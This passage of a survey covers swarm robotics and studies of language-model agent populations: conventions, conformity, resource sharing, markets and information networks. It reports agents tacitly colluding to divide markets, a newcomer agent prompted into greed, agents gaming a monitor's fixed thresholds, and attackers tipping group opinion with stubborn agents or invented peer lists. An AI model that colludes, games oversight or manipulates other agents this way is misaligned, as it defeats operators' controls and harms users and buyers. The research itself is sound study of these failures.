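The reality gap remains an open problem. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) calls it very complex and outlines opportunities for further research. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026), which concerns artistic performances by mixed groups of robots, presents its methods as ways to observe the gap and work on it during development rather than close it permanently.

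### Working back from a pattern to a rule

If the operator can describe the wanted pattern mathematically, a computer can search more directly for a rule that produces it. Kim, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Navigating the swarm*, did this for 40 simulated particles. Each particle *i* responds to every other particle *j* with a force

$$\mathbf{F}_{ij} = f(r_{ij})\,\mathbf{e}_r + g(r_{ij})\,\mathbf{e}_v$$

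where *r* is the distance between them. The first term pulls them together or pushes them apart, and the second, which applies only within a limited range, aligns their movement. A neural network looks for functions *f* and *g* that satisfy the laws of motion and produce the pattern. A ring, for example, needs only attraction, while several separate clumps need attraction at some distances and repulsion at others.

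Kim and colleagues could set a ring's radius, a flock's spread, and the time at which disordered particles lined up, with a timing error of at most 4.7 percent. They also moved one group through a series of patterns by changing its rule. A real operator could do this only if it could update every robot's rule.

In *Local Rules for Directing the Emergence of Global Properties in Complex Structures*, Slezak and Hagh (April 2026) study how to choose rules for building a structure when chance affects the outcome. They simulate builders that, like tent caterpillars, spin a network of threads between two branches. The builders have no memory and see only part of the network. Progress towards a target depends on how often a step helps and how much it helps. If one step in five adds new coverage, and each such step covers another 1 percent of the area, coverage grows by an average of 0.2 percent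 of the area per step. A better rule can make helpful steps more frequent or increase how much each one adds.

The researchers begin with builders that act at random. If these builders can't reach the target reliably, the researchers change the rule, test it with different ranges of vision, and use the results to choose a setting. In one case, two random builders fell short of a target of 80 percent coverage after 200 steps, even when they could see everything. Under a better rule, each builder estimated the coverage around it and drew whichever thread would add the most. Average coverage over 100 runs was 80.7 percent.

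Slezak and Hagh allowed a standard deviation of up to 25 percentage points around that average, so an operator who built only one network could miss the target badly. They controlled thread density more precisely. For a target of 7, three settings produced averages of 6.7, 6.7 and 7.1, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5. These experiments were all simulations, with one or two builders that affected each other only through the network. Slezak and Hagh leave open how to design direct interactions between builders.

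### Steering a flock by adding one member

All these methods require the operator to write the agents' rules. *Soft Control on Collective Behavior of a Group of Autonomous Agents* (Han, Li and Guo, 2010) proposes a method for groups whose rules the operator can't change, such as birds near an airport. In *soft control*, the operator adds and commands an agent, called a "shill", that the others treat as one of their own. The method combines directive control of the shill with structural control of the flock, since it changes only who belongs to the flock.

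The study uses a standard model of flocking in which all agents move at the same speed. At each step, each agent adopts the average direction of all agents within a certain distance, including itself. The shill jumps at each step to the agent whose direction is furthest from the target direction, and points a fixed angle β closer to the target than that agent does. If that agent is already within β of the target, the shill points in the target direction.

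If *n* agents are together and all heading in the same direction, the shill turns them by

$$\arctan\left(\frac{\sin\beta}{n+\cos\beta}\right)$$

With β at 90 degrees, a lone agent turns 45 degrees, but a group of 50 turns only about 1.1 degrees. Pointing the shill directly at the target fails completely if the agents are heading exactly the opposite way, because the shill cancels out one of them and the rest continue as before.

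Han and colleagues prove that the whole flock eventually approaches the target direction, whatever its size and wherever its members start, under these conditions:

- The operator knows the rule that the agents follow, and the rule has no random element.
- The operator can see every agent's position and direction at every step.
- The shill can jump anywhere instantly.
- All the agents start with directions within the same half-circle, from 0 up to but not including 180 degrees.
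- The agents can't tell that the shill is different.

For 50 agents, the minimum progress the proof guarantees is at most about 10^(−85) radians every 50 steps. The method can work much faster than that, since it turned a simulated flock of 50. Han and colleagues leave it to later work to study a shill that sees only nearby agents or can't jump, and they note that nobody has shown that real birds follow the model.

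### Agents that reason, talk and have their own aims

The proofs for Kilobots and TERMES depend on every robot running the program it was given. A TERMES robot can judge from adjacent stacks what others have built further away only because they all follow the same rules. An agent that preferred to finish its own corner first could leave a drop that the others couldn't cross. If agents have aims of their own, the operator has to give them a reason to obey, as with any social law.

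Soft control faces a similar problem. Flocking agents automatically include the shill's direction in their average, but a reasoning agent might notice that a newcomer behaves oddly and ignore it. Its response could also depend on earlier messages or the wording of its instructions, so the operator would have no fixed rule on which to base a proof. Stubborn agents, the closest counterpart to shills in language-model populations, therefore need their own tests. Outsiders could also add shills to an open system.

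Communication is also much easier to control in a robot swarm than among AI agents. A Kilobot can send only the messages its program defines, and only to robots within 10 cm. Agents that exchange free text over a network can spread a mistake or a plan much further in one step, and the operator may not control which agents communicate, as happened with OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents. Kilobots also have no reason to misreport a distance, but agents with shared interests could cover for one another, so neighbour checks are less dependable among them.

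The failures don depend on the robots' simplicity, so they may carry over to language-model agents more readily than the successes. Rare faults become common in any population that is large enough and runs long enough. An optimiser that tunes instructions or rules on a simulated population of language-model agents could also exploit that population's quirks, as the evolved networks exploited walls that robots could slide along. Limiting the agents to a few tested behaviours, as Chocolate does, would reduce this risk, but it would also remove much of the flexibility that would lead an operator to choose such agents.

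## Experiments that align or instruct each language-model agent

The designers of the Kilobots wrote every rule their robots followed. Operators of language-model agents have less exact control, but they can choose a model that a developer has trained to behave well and give each agent written instructions. Both methods are forms of directive control that act on one agent at a time. To test whether agents that behave well individually also behave well as a group, researchers run many copies of a model, let them interact, and compare the group's choices with those of a single copy.

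### How a group settles on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses the "naming game", a standard test of how conventions form. A program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chooses a name from a list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five interactions, but its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger group.

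The agents aren't rewarded for agreement across the whole group, but with each of the four models tested, all the agents in a group ended up using the same letter. This also happened in groups of 200 agents.

Some letters won much more often than others. Sometimes the agents favoured the winning letter from the start. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, for example, they overwhelmingly picked A, and the group settled on A too. Favourites also emerged among agents that had none at first. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 that had to choose between Q and M picked M 50.8 percent of the time in their first interaction, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction, they picked M 56.3 percent of the time.

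Agents reacted differently to two failures depending on the order in which they had played M and Q. An agent that played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85 percent of the time. One that played Q and then M, and failed both times, went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Once M had a small lead, agents met it more often in successful interactions and kept using it.

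Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must also test alignment at the level of the group. Their data suggest an easier partial check, because the bias towards M appears in a single agent if the tester gives it an invented history. The history has to cover at least two interactions, because agents that remembered only one showed no significant preference overall. However, the number of possible histories grows quickly. Five interactions can produce 1,024 different histories with two possible names, and ten billion with ten.

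The researchers also added "committed" agents that always used a rival name, to see what share of the group it took to overturn an established convention. The share ranged from 2 percent for one Llama 3 model to 67 percent for a Llama 2 model, and it depended heavily on which name the group had settled on. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 percent.

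### Whether the agents already knew the game

The training data of language models probably includes papers on the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may just have repeated text from their training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted that everyone would converge.

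Barrie and Törnberg also object that convergence is partly built into the simulation code, which makes agents discard all other names after a match and so makes another match on the same name more likely.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models had described a game between two players. When asked directly, the models always answered that they faced a single opponent. An agent that followed its own advice and stuck to its first successful name would make it harder for the whole group to agree, because different pairs start with different names. Recall of training data also can't easily explain why committed agents could overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 groups dropped one unprompted, since the textbook advice is to keep a convention that works. The discarding rule treats all names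 alike, so it can't explain why some win more often.

The reply is convincing about which name wins, but less convincing about why agents try to match each other at all. They may well have learned to do so from descriptions of such games. That possibility matters a great deal to anyone who uses these agents as stand-ins for people. It matters less to an operator, because the agents conform either way, but an operator can't assume that they will also conform in a situation that doesn't resemble a familiar game. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a serious problem for this kind of research in general.

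### Why a small trial can mislead

Most of these experiments compare one agent with a group of a fixed size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Because running thousands of language-model agents is expensive, they first measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then simulated large groups by drawing choices from these probabilities, and checked that the results closely matched those from the models themselves.

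They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. In groups of 24, interaction had three kinds of effect:

- It amplified an existing bias. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than their first choices would suggest.
- It created a bias where there had been almost none, as with "White" and "African".
- It reversed a bias. Agents that individually leaned towards "straight" settled on "gay".

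Single agents from all four models treated "her" and "his" nearly alike, but groups running on Qwen and Phi converged on "her", and groups running on GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out as the group grows, and small asymmetries in how agents react decide it instead. As group size increased, the share of GPT-4o runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 percent to 72, 98 and then 100 percent. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

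An operator that tests a system with five agents and then deploys five hundred could therefore see a bias that didn't appear in the test. Extrapolation can also fail, since large Llama groups sometimes failed to agree on two of the word pairs.

### When a majority outweighs the agents' own bias

The naming game rewards agents for matching each other. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed this reward and had agents choose between opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". Their main experiments used groups of 50 agents, nine models and one hundred pairs of opinions. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' opinions, and prompted it to choose which opinion to support. The agent had no memory of its previous answers.

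Nearly all the results fit one formula. Let *m* be the first opinion's lead, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. If 30 of 50 agents support it, *m* is 0.2. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is then

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\}$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, and *h* is the agent's own bias, which is positive if it favours the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

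Suppose the agents have no bias and 60 percent of them support opinion A. If β = 1, an agent picks A about 60 percent of the time, so the split stays the same on average. If β = 2, it picks A 69 percent of the time, so the lead tends to grow. A majority can sustain itself only if β is greater than 1.

Now suppose the agents are biased towards A but most of them currently support B. Once agents have responded to a lead of *m*, the new lead is on average 2*P*(*m*) − 1, or tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. The group stays where it is if this equals *m*. Writing B's lead as *x*, so that *m* = −*x*, gives

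$$x=\tanh[\beta(x-h)],\qquad\text{or}\qquad h=x-\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(x)}{\beta}$$

The second version gives the bias that exactly balances a lead of *x*. As *x* increases from zero, this value first rises and then falls. The peak is the largest bias that any majority can withstand. It comes where the slope, 1 − 1/[β(1 − *x*²)], is zero, which means *x* = √(1 − 1/β). Putting this back into the equation gives the boundary:

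$$h_c=\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta}-\frac1\beta\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta}$$

At β = 2, *x* is about 0.71 and *h*_c is about 0.27. A majority for B can persist only if the bias towards A is smaller than *h*_c.

A bias of 0.27 is fairly strong, since an agent with it would choose A about 74 percent of the time if the others were evenly divided. With a bias of 0.2, the figure is 69 percent, and a group that starts evenly divided should settle on A. But if more than about 36 of the 50 agents start with B, the formula predicts that the group will settle with about 47 of them supporting B. This state can last a very long time, although a long enough run of chance choices could end it.

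De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary on 20 random opinion pairs for each model. They started each group with 95 percent of its agents on the side the model disfavoured and ran ten simulations per pair. The boundary correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed on that side from those where they moved to the favoured one. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first. When 90 percent of agents started with the second, nearly all of them stayed there. Groups using the same model ended up at "renewable energy" from every starting point.

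The share of opinion pairs inside the boundary was over 60 percent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B conformed less and had fewer pairs at risk.

An earlier study by De Marzo's group also found that more capable models tend to conform more. According to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), the study had agents choose between two meaningless options and estimated how large a group could get before agreement became very unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000, the largest number tested. This conformity helps large groups coordinate, but it can also get them stuck.

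### What the conformity results mean for alignment

De Marzo and colleagues call the locked groups "misaligned", meaning that the group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start. This is weaker than the usual meaning. The opinion pairs include cats versus dogs and pizza versus pasta, and many of the others are political questions on which an operator may not want its agents to take sides. The pairs most at risk are also those on which the model has little bias. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents trained to firmly refuse to do something harmful would do it because others did.

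It does show that asking each agent for its view in isolation can't establish what the group will do. An operator could instead measure β and *h* by showing one agent made-up lists of opinions, and then use the formula. They would have to repeat this for each prompt, because although the S-shaped curve held up under five wordings, β and *h* changed enough that a pair could be at risk under one wording and safe under another. In larger groups, up to 500 agents, conformity stayed the same or rose while bias tended to fall, so a test with few agents could again be too optimistic.

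The setting was also unusually favourable to conformity. Agents saw everyone's opinion but nobody's reasons, and they could reply only with an opinion. The researchers turned off extended reasoning, or set it to the minimum, in the models that offered it. An agent that could remember its earlier arguments, check a fact or see only a few neighbours might resist conforming for longer. It might also become more attached to a bad position, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two.

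### Stubborn agents that leave again

De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion, like the shills in soft control. When 35 stubborn agents supporting "biological sex classification" joined 50 regular ones, the regular agents switched to that opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents left. No agent remembered the episode, but each new choice responded to the majority that the episode had created. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion once the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

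According to the paper's abstract, "small numbers of adversarial agents" can cause irreversible shifts. Thirty-five is not small next to 50, as it makes up 41 percent of the enlarged group. It was probably more than necessary, because another experiment with the same opinions produced switches in both directions with at most 30. The paper also reports that fewer than 10 percent are enough in some cases.

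The paper's formula for the tipping point, which matched the observed thresholds well, helps show when this is possible. At β = 2, tipping 50 regular agents takes about 10 stubborn ones if the regular agents have no bias, and about 20 if they have a bias of 0.2 against the new opinion. Tipping a group with fewer than 10 percent stubborn agents requires β below about 1.5 and a small bias. Strong conformity protects an existing consensus as well as a new one, so the most conformist groups are not the easiest to capture. Bias toward the original opinion also makes the damage easier for an operator to reverse. In the example with a bias of 0.2, about 2 stubborn agents on the original side would be enough to bring the group back.

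However, an attacker may not need many agents. Agents respond to the opinions they see, so a small minority can look larger by posting more often. An attacker could even show a single agent a list of invented peers. Counting a group's members is therefore a poor defence unless the operator also controls what the agents see.

### Instructions that produce a division of labour

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether telling agents how to treat the others can make a group coordinate without communication. The agents in the conformity experiments got no such instructions. In Riedl's experiment, each agent proposed a whole number, and the group won when the numbers added up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there were.

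Agents that all think alike do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. Ten identical whole-number guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so they can never hit a target of 537. If the total is too high, all ten agents lower their guesses together and overshoot. To win, some agents have to keep their guesses the same while others adjust.

Riedl compared three prompts in groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

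To measure coordination, Riedl looked for *synergy*, which is information that agents provide jointly but not separately. If two agents each pick a number, knowing whether one number is odd tells you nothing about whether the total is odd, but knowing both settles it. One of his tests compares how well the group's current error *V* predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses *X* predict it:

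$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here *I* is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. A positive *S* means that the group's state contains predictive information beyond what the separate guesses provide. Riedl also tested whether the pattern depended on which agent did what and when, by shuffling the agents' identities or shifting their guesses in time.

Groups given only the rules showed structure over time but little coordination between agents. Personas made agents consistently different, with some always guessing lower than others. These differences also complemented one another in service of the goal only when the instruction was added. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a measure of the group's stability was indistinguishable from zero under the first two prompts and much higher under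 the third. Performance improved only when a group had both integration and differences between its agents.

This is good evidence that a short instruction can change how a group works. But the instruction always came with personas, so we can't tell whether it would have worked alone. Riedl also didn't try to show that the group was better than a single agent, and adding agents made the task harder. In 7,150 preliminary games, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 percent, so the odds for 15 agents were about 37 percent of those for three.

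### Instructions that help agents share a resource

In the guessing game, every agent has the same goal, but agents that share a limited resource, as in the Harvest game, have a reason to take more than their share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a version of this problem for language models. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit, but collapses if less than 5 tons are left. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

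If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time, and the group catches 600 tons in a year. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the agents empty the lake in the third, with a total catch of 160 tons. Agents can foresee that the extra 2 tons each will empty the lake only if they work out the stock for the next few months.

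The prompts explained the rules without encouraging greed or cooperation. Each model played each scenario five times. The table shows how often the resource lasted all twelve months.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

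These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The reasons for failure may still apply. Piatti and colleagues found that most models couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches on the group. Overuse was 21 percent lower when agents could communicate, and most of what they said was negotiation.

Adding one instruction made the resource last significantly longer. The instruction draws on *universalization*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it as telling each agent, while the agent decides how much to take, that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. This gives the agents both a moral idea and the result of a calculation they tended to get wrong. The operator has to know how the resource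 grows to supply that amount, and an agent that understood the limit could still choose to exceed it.

Piatti and colleagues tested this last problem by adding a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to develop a sustainable norm. The newcomer was instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The share of runs that lasted fell from 53 to 33 percent, a difference of only three runs in fifteen. The agents' average catch fell much more, from 66 tons to about 35, and was shared less equally. In one run, the other four talked the newcomer into taking less, but they had no way to force it to.

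The newcomer ran on the same model as the other agents, so a few lines of text were enough to make a cooperative agent greedy. An operator that admits other people's agents doesn't write their instructions. Even for the operator's own agents, an instruction that forbids something profitable, such as a written ban on collusion, is more demanding than a hint about how to reach a goal they already have. Later research has moved towards giving agents ways to restrain one another. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-governance in a GovSim setting and cites work on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation among language-model agents.

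## Experiments that change the rules around language-model agents

When a prompt bans collusion, agents must give up profit to comply and face no penalty if they don't. *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared such a ban with published rules and automatic penalties in a simulated market where language models ran the firms.

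### How two firms divide a market

The firms make two goods, A and B. Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, while firm 2 can make A for $50 and B for $40. In each round, both firms choose how much of each good to make, up to 100 units in total. A good's price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit the firms produce between them. Each model's prompt includes an instruction to maximise its firm's long-run profit, a record of up to 30 past rounds, and the model's own notes. The firms can't send each other messages.

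If each firm chooses its best response to the other, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. In *market division*, each firm makes only its cheaper good and leaves the other to its rival. Each firm then earns the most, $1,800 a round, by making 60 units and selling them at $70. Either firm could make another $200 in the short run by producing 20 units of its rival's good, which would cost the rival $600, so division lasts only if both forgo that gain. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that firms run by OpenAI models divided the market in all ten runs, although nobody had told them to collude.

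Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. Some pairs had no governance. Others had a fixed notice in their prompts that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored. The remaining pairs operated under an institution, which worked as follows:

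1. A program checks the firms' past quantities for signs of coordination. These include one firm dominating a good, a firm concentrating on one good, and both firms changing output in the same direction at once.
2. When the program first finds such signs, it issues a public warning, which costs the firm nothing.
3. If the signs persist, it fines the firm 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200.
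4. After a long enough streak of coordination, it can suspend the firm for a period such as five rounds, during which the firm produces nothing.
5. Two clean rounds earn the firm a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. A firm that keeps complying returns to good standing.

In every round, each firm's prompt showed both firms' current status and explained how to recover from a penalty.

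### When a fine is large enough

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, penalties are enough to deter market division if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here Δπ is how much more a firm earns per round by dividing the market than by competing, *p* is the probability that the institution detects and penalises it, and *S* is the expected cost of the penalty. In this market, Δπ is $1,800 − $1,444, or about $356. A 35 percent fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so it deters division if the chance of a fine is at least 356/630, or about 56 percent. The required chance falls to about 26 percent at the 75 percent rate and about 20 percent at the 100 percent rate.

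The calculation treats each round separately, but enforcement takes time. In runs where the institution acted, its first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. By then, a firm that had divided the market for four rounds would have gained about $1,422, and the first sanction is only a warning. The firm could then diversify until the warning expired and go back to dividing the market, without paying a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that designers should test for. Fining innocent firms also weakens deterrence, because a firm that expects fines either way has less reason to compete.

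### What the ban and the institution achieved

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each regime 90 times and graded each run by how far the firms had moved from competition towards market division. A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm put more than about 84 percent of its output into one good, compared with 64 percent under competition.

| Degree of collusion | No governance | Written ban | Institution |
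|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The institution reduced the average grade for all six pairings of models. Over the 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but suspended firms only 12 times. Its rules blocked another 244 suspensions because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough.

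The ban lowered the average collusion score for pairs of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60, on a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). Each average comes from only 15 runs, so the increase for GPT-5 Mini may be due to chance. The notice containing the ban also told each firm to set the quantities that maximised its own profit, which may have limited the ban's effect.

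The experiment is good evidence that the institution as a whole works better than this ban, but weaker evidence that the fines were responsible. The institution's notices also included an instruction to "diversify across commodities" and a count of the clean rounds firms had completed, and they changed every round, while the ban was a fixed text. Testing the institution with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines added. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also chose the institution's settings by testing which ones reduced severe collusion, though they then fixed the settings and collected new runs for the final comparison.

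Another problem is that the detector and the grade both rely on the same two quantities, concentration and specialisation. Firms that learned to avoid penalties would therefore score better even if they raised prices another way, such as by both producing less of each good. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may game fixed thresholds. For example, firms get relief from penalties once a good's concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares, is 0.65 or lower. One firm can hold about 77 percent of the market and still qualify, although that counts as moderate collusion on the study's own scale.

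The profit figures also raise doubts about whether buyers gained. Without governance, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run. Competing firms would together earn about $2,889 a round, so they would reach that total in about 28 rounds. If these runs lasted 50 rounds, as Lin and colleagues' runs did, the ungoverned firms earned only about 55 percent as much as competing firms would have, probably because they produced too much. They had divided the market, but in that case they wouldn't have been overcharging anyone. Average prices would be better evidence of whether buyers gained than market shares are.

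The market also had only two firms, and no others could enter. With more firms, market division may be harder to sustain, but it may also be harder to tell who is responsible for it.

### Choosing what agents can see

An operator that can't change payoffs may still control what agents know about one another. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested this kind of control by changing the *observation network*, which determines which agents can see which other agents' past actions. They ran ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, through 1,080 episodes of 20 rounds each, across six games.

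By default, each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result, such as the total contributed. The operator could add links, each letting one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. The agents couldn't send messages. Ten agents can have up to 90 links. Ilami and Heydari tested seven numbers of links from 0 to 90, placing the links at random and running each setting 12 times per game.

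The table gives the group's welfare, with later rounds counting slightly less than earlier ones. In the guessing game, welfare is negative because it measures the distance from the target.

| Game | What each agent decides | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Take a safe reward, or pay to try an unknown one that turns out to be better | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing | Pick a number so that the group's total hits a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
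| Stag hunt | Hunt a hare, or a stag that pays more but only if all ten agents hunt it | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | Keep tokens, or give them to a pool that benefits everyone | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Threshold public goods | Keep tokens, or give them to a project that pays only after reaching a hidden total | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Bar | Stay at home, or go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than seven go | 192 | 125 |

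In the first three games, agents are drawn to choices that are broadly good for the group. More links helped in the discovery and guessing games but made no statistically significant difference in the stag hunt. In the other three games, private and group interests conflict, and welfare tended to fall as the number of links grew.

The public-goods game had the largest fall. Each token an agent gives away returns half a token to that agent and five to the group as a whole. An agent that gives all 20 of its tokens therefore ends up 10 tokens worse off, while the group ends up 80 better off. Judging from the welfare figures, agents gave an average of about 13 tokens each per round when they couldn't see the others' choices, but only about 6 when they saw everyone's.

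The agents scored poorly in the bar game even without links. The group would have scored about 821 if exactly six agents had gone every night. With all the links, it scored 125, slightly less than the 128 it would have earned if everyone had always stayed home.

### Why seeing more can hurt

Ilami and Heydari's explanation is that agents respond to the actions they see, so links spread whatever behaviour is already common. In the discovery game, agents follow another's successful experiment to the better reward, but in the public-goods game, seeing a low contribution leads them to give less. The classical results on harmful public information instead concern agents that use information rationally.

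They checked the explanation by comparing how each agent's next move related to the past actions of agents it could see and agents it couldn't. The visible agents distinctly influenced its moves in all six games. In the public-goods game, when the visible agents had given one token less on average, an agent next contributed 0.38 tokens less, other things equal. In the bar game, agents tended to do the opposite of what they had seen. That can also hurt the group if many agents stay home after the same crowded night, as when the servers' users all responded to the last queue.

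However, imitation alone doesn't explain why contributions fell, because agents could have copied generous contributors instead. Ilami and Heydari acknowledge that both the agents and the payoffs affect which behaviour spreads. An operator therefore can't predict the effect of more links from the rules of the game alone.

In the threshold game, welfare fell to 3,057 at 40 links, recovered to 3,572 at 70 and dropped to its lowest point at 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that a moderate number of links helped agents coordinate on reaching the threshold, and that free-riding took over again with more links. Results varied much more between runs in this middle range, so the recovery may be partly due to chance.

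### Two clusters of agents

Ilami and Heydari then fixed the number of links at 40 and compared four ways of arranging them. One had a few highly connected hubs, one gave every agent the same number of links, and one mixed the whole group well. The fourth was a "barbell" of two tight clusters with a weak connection between them.

The arrangement made little difference in the games where interests agreed. In the other three, the barbell had the lowest average welfare and the hubs had the highest:

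| Game | Hubs | Equal links | Well mixed | Barbell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 8,870 | 8,761 | 8,032 | 6,189 |
| Threshold public goods | 3,567 | 3,135 | 3,425 | 3,110 |
| Bar | 163 | 124 | 151 | 110 |

Ilami and Heydari suggest that this happens because clusters sustain bad behaviour, even though a weak connection should slow its spread. Once several agents in a cluster give little, its members see mostly one another's low contributions and few examples from outside. In many models of human cooperation, clusters have the opposite effect because groups of cooperators do well and their strategy spreads. The language-model agents didn't select strategies by success in this way.

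The explanation is plausible but not established. Even in the barbell, every agent received the anonymous summary, so no cluster was completely cut off from what the group was doing. The barbell also differed from the other networks in several ways, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Only the public-goods game gives strong evidence that the barbell was the worst arrangement. In the threshold game, it did about as badly as the network with equal links, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

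### How far one model can carry the result

Using identical copies of one model made it easier to attribute changes in behaviour to the links, but it also meant that all 1,080 episodes tested only Qwen2.5-7B under one set of prompts. More runs would make the estimate for that model more precise, but they wouldn't show whether other models react the same way. In the conformity experiments, results differed greatly between models and even between wordings.

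The study also used only six games, three on each side, so a perfect split between help and harm has a one-in-twenty chance of occurring at random. Ilami and Heydari adjusted some games in pilot runs until information could change the result, for instance by requiring all ten agents to join the stag hunt. That was sensible for an experiment, but it means the games can't show how often information matters in ordinary systems. They describe the pattern as a regularity within one population of agents and call for tests on other models.

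Making agents visible to one another isn't automatically safe. An operator can test the effect by running the same agents with and without the links and seeing which behaviour spreads. The experiment changed only what the agents saw, so it isn't evidence against letting the operator see everything.

### Search results and fast replies

Agents in a marketplace may have thousands of possible partners, so the platform has to decide which ones they see and in what order. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied these choices in a simulated market that Microsoft built. Assistant agents represent customers, and service agents represent businesses such as Mexican restaurants. An assistant searches for restaurants, asks about menus and facilities, receives offers and pays for one.

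In the simulation, a purchase has value only if it meets all of the customer's requirements. If a customer wants a meal with outdoor seating and the meal's average price is $10, a suitable one is worth twice that, or $20. The customer gains $11 by paying $9 for it, but loses the $9 if the restaurant has no outdoor seating.

Assistants running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when the platform gave them the three best matches. They did worse with a more realistic search, in which they wrote their own queries and received lists based on menu items. The platform's search engine therefore had a large effect on results even when the agents stayed the same.

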